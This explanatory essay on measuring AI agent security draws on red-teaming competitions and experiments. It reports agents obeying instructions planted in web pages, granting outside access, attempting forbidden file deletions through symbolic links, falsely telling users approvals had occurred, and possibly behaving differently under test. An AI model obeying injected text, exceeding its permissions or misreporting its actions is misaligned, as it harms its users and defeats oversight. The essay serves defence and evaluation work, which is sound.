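Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could read the conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real impostor would usually know less. But the rates average attempts by beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. The researchers found five groups of "universal" attacks, templates that worked in several scenarios with small changes, and in four of the groups every attack came from a single participant. The most successful template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.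 The researchers warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

Testers can also use the competition's results to find stronger attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A firm with a weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on a robust one. The results are relevant to spoofing as well as to prompt injection in general, because attacks that imitated user and assistant messages were among the three kinds that transferred best, with a success rate of around 30%.

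More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a science benchmark correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31), and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers do. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A separate bug bounty tests both the models and the software around them by offering prizes for attacks on production harnesses.

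### Attackers who retry

If an impostor can try *n* times, and each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that resists 99% of false messages would probably pay an impostor who could send it a hundred. If each message independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

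This calculation fails when attempts are related. Suppose the 1% arises because one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An impostor who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks a wording at random each time has a 63% chance. An impostor who learns from each refusal may do better. If the harness blocks a sender after five refused requests, the 63% chance falls to about 5%, unless the impostor can open new accounts.

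CAISI's tests show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. On five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when tried once. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the odds of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion. Even an independent chance of 10% would have produced at least one success 93% of the time. Retrying helped attacks that worked occasionally, but the ones that never worked in 25 attempts therefore probably had little or no chance against those tasks.

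The average also combined very different kinds of harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. CAISI recommends examining each task's success rate and consequences separately.

Successes in the competition were also clustered. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each with an independent 0.5% chance, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. So even if the average success rate at Ana's firm were 0.5%, one kind of request could succeed fairly often.

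### A deceived model and an enforced check

The rates so far describe what models do, but a deployment may also have checks that don't depend on the model. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured both in one experiment. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to summarise a web page. A two-sentence note on the page said that work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and linked to a consent screen for an outside application. In the other, a page supplied an address to which a service would send the account's billing data. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and worked in the user's signed-in browser. Without a defence, they gave the outside party access in all 73 runs.

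Hossen then added a check at the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the approvals named in the user's task, and it rejected all others. The model failed in all 70 attack runs, and the agents sent 103 unauthorized requests, including retries. The service rejected every request, so the account stayed safe in every run.

A request to summarise a page authorizes no approvals, so a working check was bound to reject any approval sent during that task. The service's perfect score is therefore not a statistical estimate, as a model's score is, and more runs would add little evidence. Hossen's controls were more informative. The service accepted the approval in all 73 runs where the task had named it. When the task named one account and the page another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused each time.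 GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent nothing.

Suppose someone posing as the travel desk asks Ana's agent to pay €240 to a new account. The harness doesn't verify the sender, but the payment service accepts only payees that Ana's firm listed before the trip.

1. The model reads the message and believes it.
2. It calls the payment tool with the amount and the new account.
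3. The harness attaches the agent's genuine credential, and the payment service verifies it successfully.
4. The service compares the account with the firm's list, finds no match and refuses the payment. The wording of the impostor's message cannot affect this comparison.
5. The agent tells Ana what happened.

The attack can continue through the agent's final message to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with the check in place, Hossen's agents ended by telling the user to approve the access request. In two more, they wrongly reported that someone had approved it. A user who followed this advice would approve access that the service had just refused the agent. The harness should therefore show Ana the service's decision directly and treat the agent's explanation as possibly part of the attack.

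Suppose the impostor instead asks for a worse room costing €395 at a hotel on the firm's list. The payee is approved and the amount is within the limit, so the service pays. If the model accepts 60% of such messages as genuine, the impostor's success rate is 0% with the new account and 60% with the room. An average of 30% would describe neither case, and an impostor who knew the rules would ask for the room.

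Leong's sandbox produced a similar contrast when a false instruction came from a trusted program. Agents with valid permission for the folder deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. Agents with no permission to delete anything still attempted a deletion in 105 of 150 trials, but the gate blocked every attempt.

A check can also have a flaw that lets an attack through every time. Some of Leong's deletion attempts used a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location) that was inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34 of these attempts, while a check that followed the link blocked them all. In an experiment by Lazer and colleagues, agents checked a link while it led to a permitted file, and the attacker redirected it to a private file before they opened it. All four frameworks read the private file because nothing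 repeated the check when the file was opened.

Trials also need to test which actions a check covers. In three of Leong's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a code-execution tool that the gate did not cover. The sandbox ran nothing, but a real system might have run the code. Hossen's check likewise protects only the requests that pass through it. The service must also know that an agent is using the session, and receive the list of approvals through a channel that no web page can alter. If Ana asked her agent only to "finish the setup", the list would be empty and the service would refuse legitimate approvals as well.

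### Why most alarms can be false

The firm might add a detector that flags suspected impostors. Suppose it catches 95% of impostors and wrongly flags 2% of genuine visitors. If 1% of visitors are impostors, then among 10,000 visitors:

- 100 are impostors, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 198 of them.

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32%, are correct. This share depends heavily on how common impostors are, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

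| Share of visitors who are impostors | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Many trials use equal numbers of genuine and false requests, as in the first row. A vendor could truthfully report that 98% of its detector's alarms were correct in such a trial, yet most alarms could be false for a customer with few impostors. For 90% of alarms to be correct when 1% of visitors are impostors, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in every 940 genuine visitors.

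The same calculation applies to the automated check of agent cards by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues. Bad cards made up 9% of the live cards they collected. If 1% of the cards Ana's agent read were bad, and GPT-5.5 judged those cards with the same error rates, only about 15% of its warnings would be correct.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm leads to a quick second check, such as asking the visitor to sign a fresh challenge, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to cancel a booking. An operator also needs to estimate the share of impostors from its own confirmed cases, because a trial's designers choose the share in the trial.

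### Whether models behave differently in tests

A model may suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then treat a supposed travel desk more cautiously than it would at work, so the trial would underestimate the danger. The trial could also overestimate the danger, because a model that thinks the bank is imaginary has less reason to refuse a payment. In comments to NIST on agent security, Apollo Research described evaluation awareness as a threat vector and recommended developing methods to address it. This shows that specialists take the problem seriously, but not how much suspicion changes the results of spoofing trials.

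One of Hossen's comparisons offers indirect evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to treat web pages as untrusted and to approve only what the user's task required. It still approved the outside application in 7 of 10 runs when the pages used neutral wording. It did so in only 1 of 10 runs when the web addresses named each party's role, the page's code marked the note as untrusted, and the consent screen used standard OAuth terms. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time.

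The labels may have helped the model apply the instruction or made the pages look like a test, and the two versions also differed in other ways. Without the instruction, the agent approved the application in all ten runs on each version, so the labels alone did not make it cautious. The neutral pages had addresses ending in *localhost*, which could also have suggested a test, yet agents with no defence approved every request there. The comparison is good evidence that artificial labels can make a defence look stronger than it is, but weak evidence that the model recognised a test.

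A direct experiment would send the agent the same genuine and spoofed requests in two environments that differed only in signs of a test, such as placeholder company names. If the agent refused more spoofed requests in the obvious test but accepted genuine ones equally often in both, its awareness of being tested would be a likely explanation. The designers could also ask the model after each run whether it had suspected a test.

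Ana's firm could also send false travel-desk messages to the agent in its normal workplace, with the staff's consent and the payment service set to block any resulting transfer. The agent would then see fewer signs that it was being tested. Evaluation awareness matters less for enforced checks, because the payment service blocks transfers to unlisted accounts whether or not the model treats the message as a test.

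### The strongest claim each result supports

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A single break-in | This attack can succeed against this agent in this configuration. One success gives no useful estimate of how often. |
| No successes in a trial of a model | The success rate for these attacks, in this configuration, is probably below the upper bound for that number of runs. |
| A large difference between labels | If only the labels changed, they affected this agent's behaviour in these tasks. If the models changed too, the labels may not be the cause. |
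| An enforced check that rejects every false request | The check works for the kinds of request and the routes that the trial covered. |
| A survey of live servers | This share of the servers that the researchers found and could test had the flaw at that time. |
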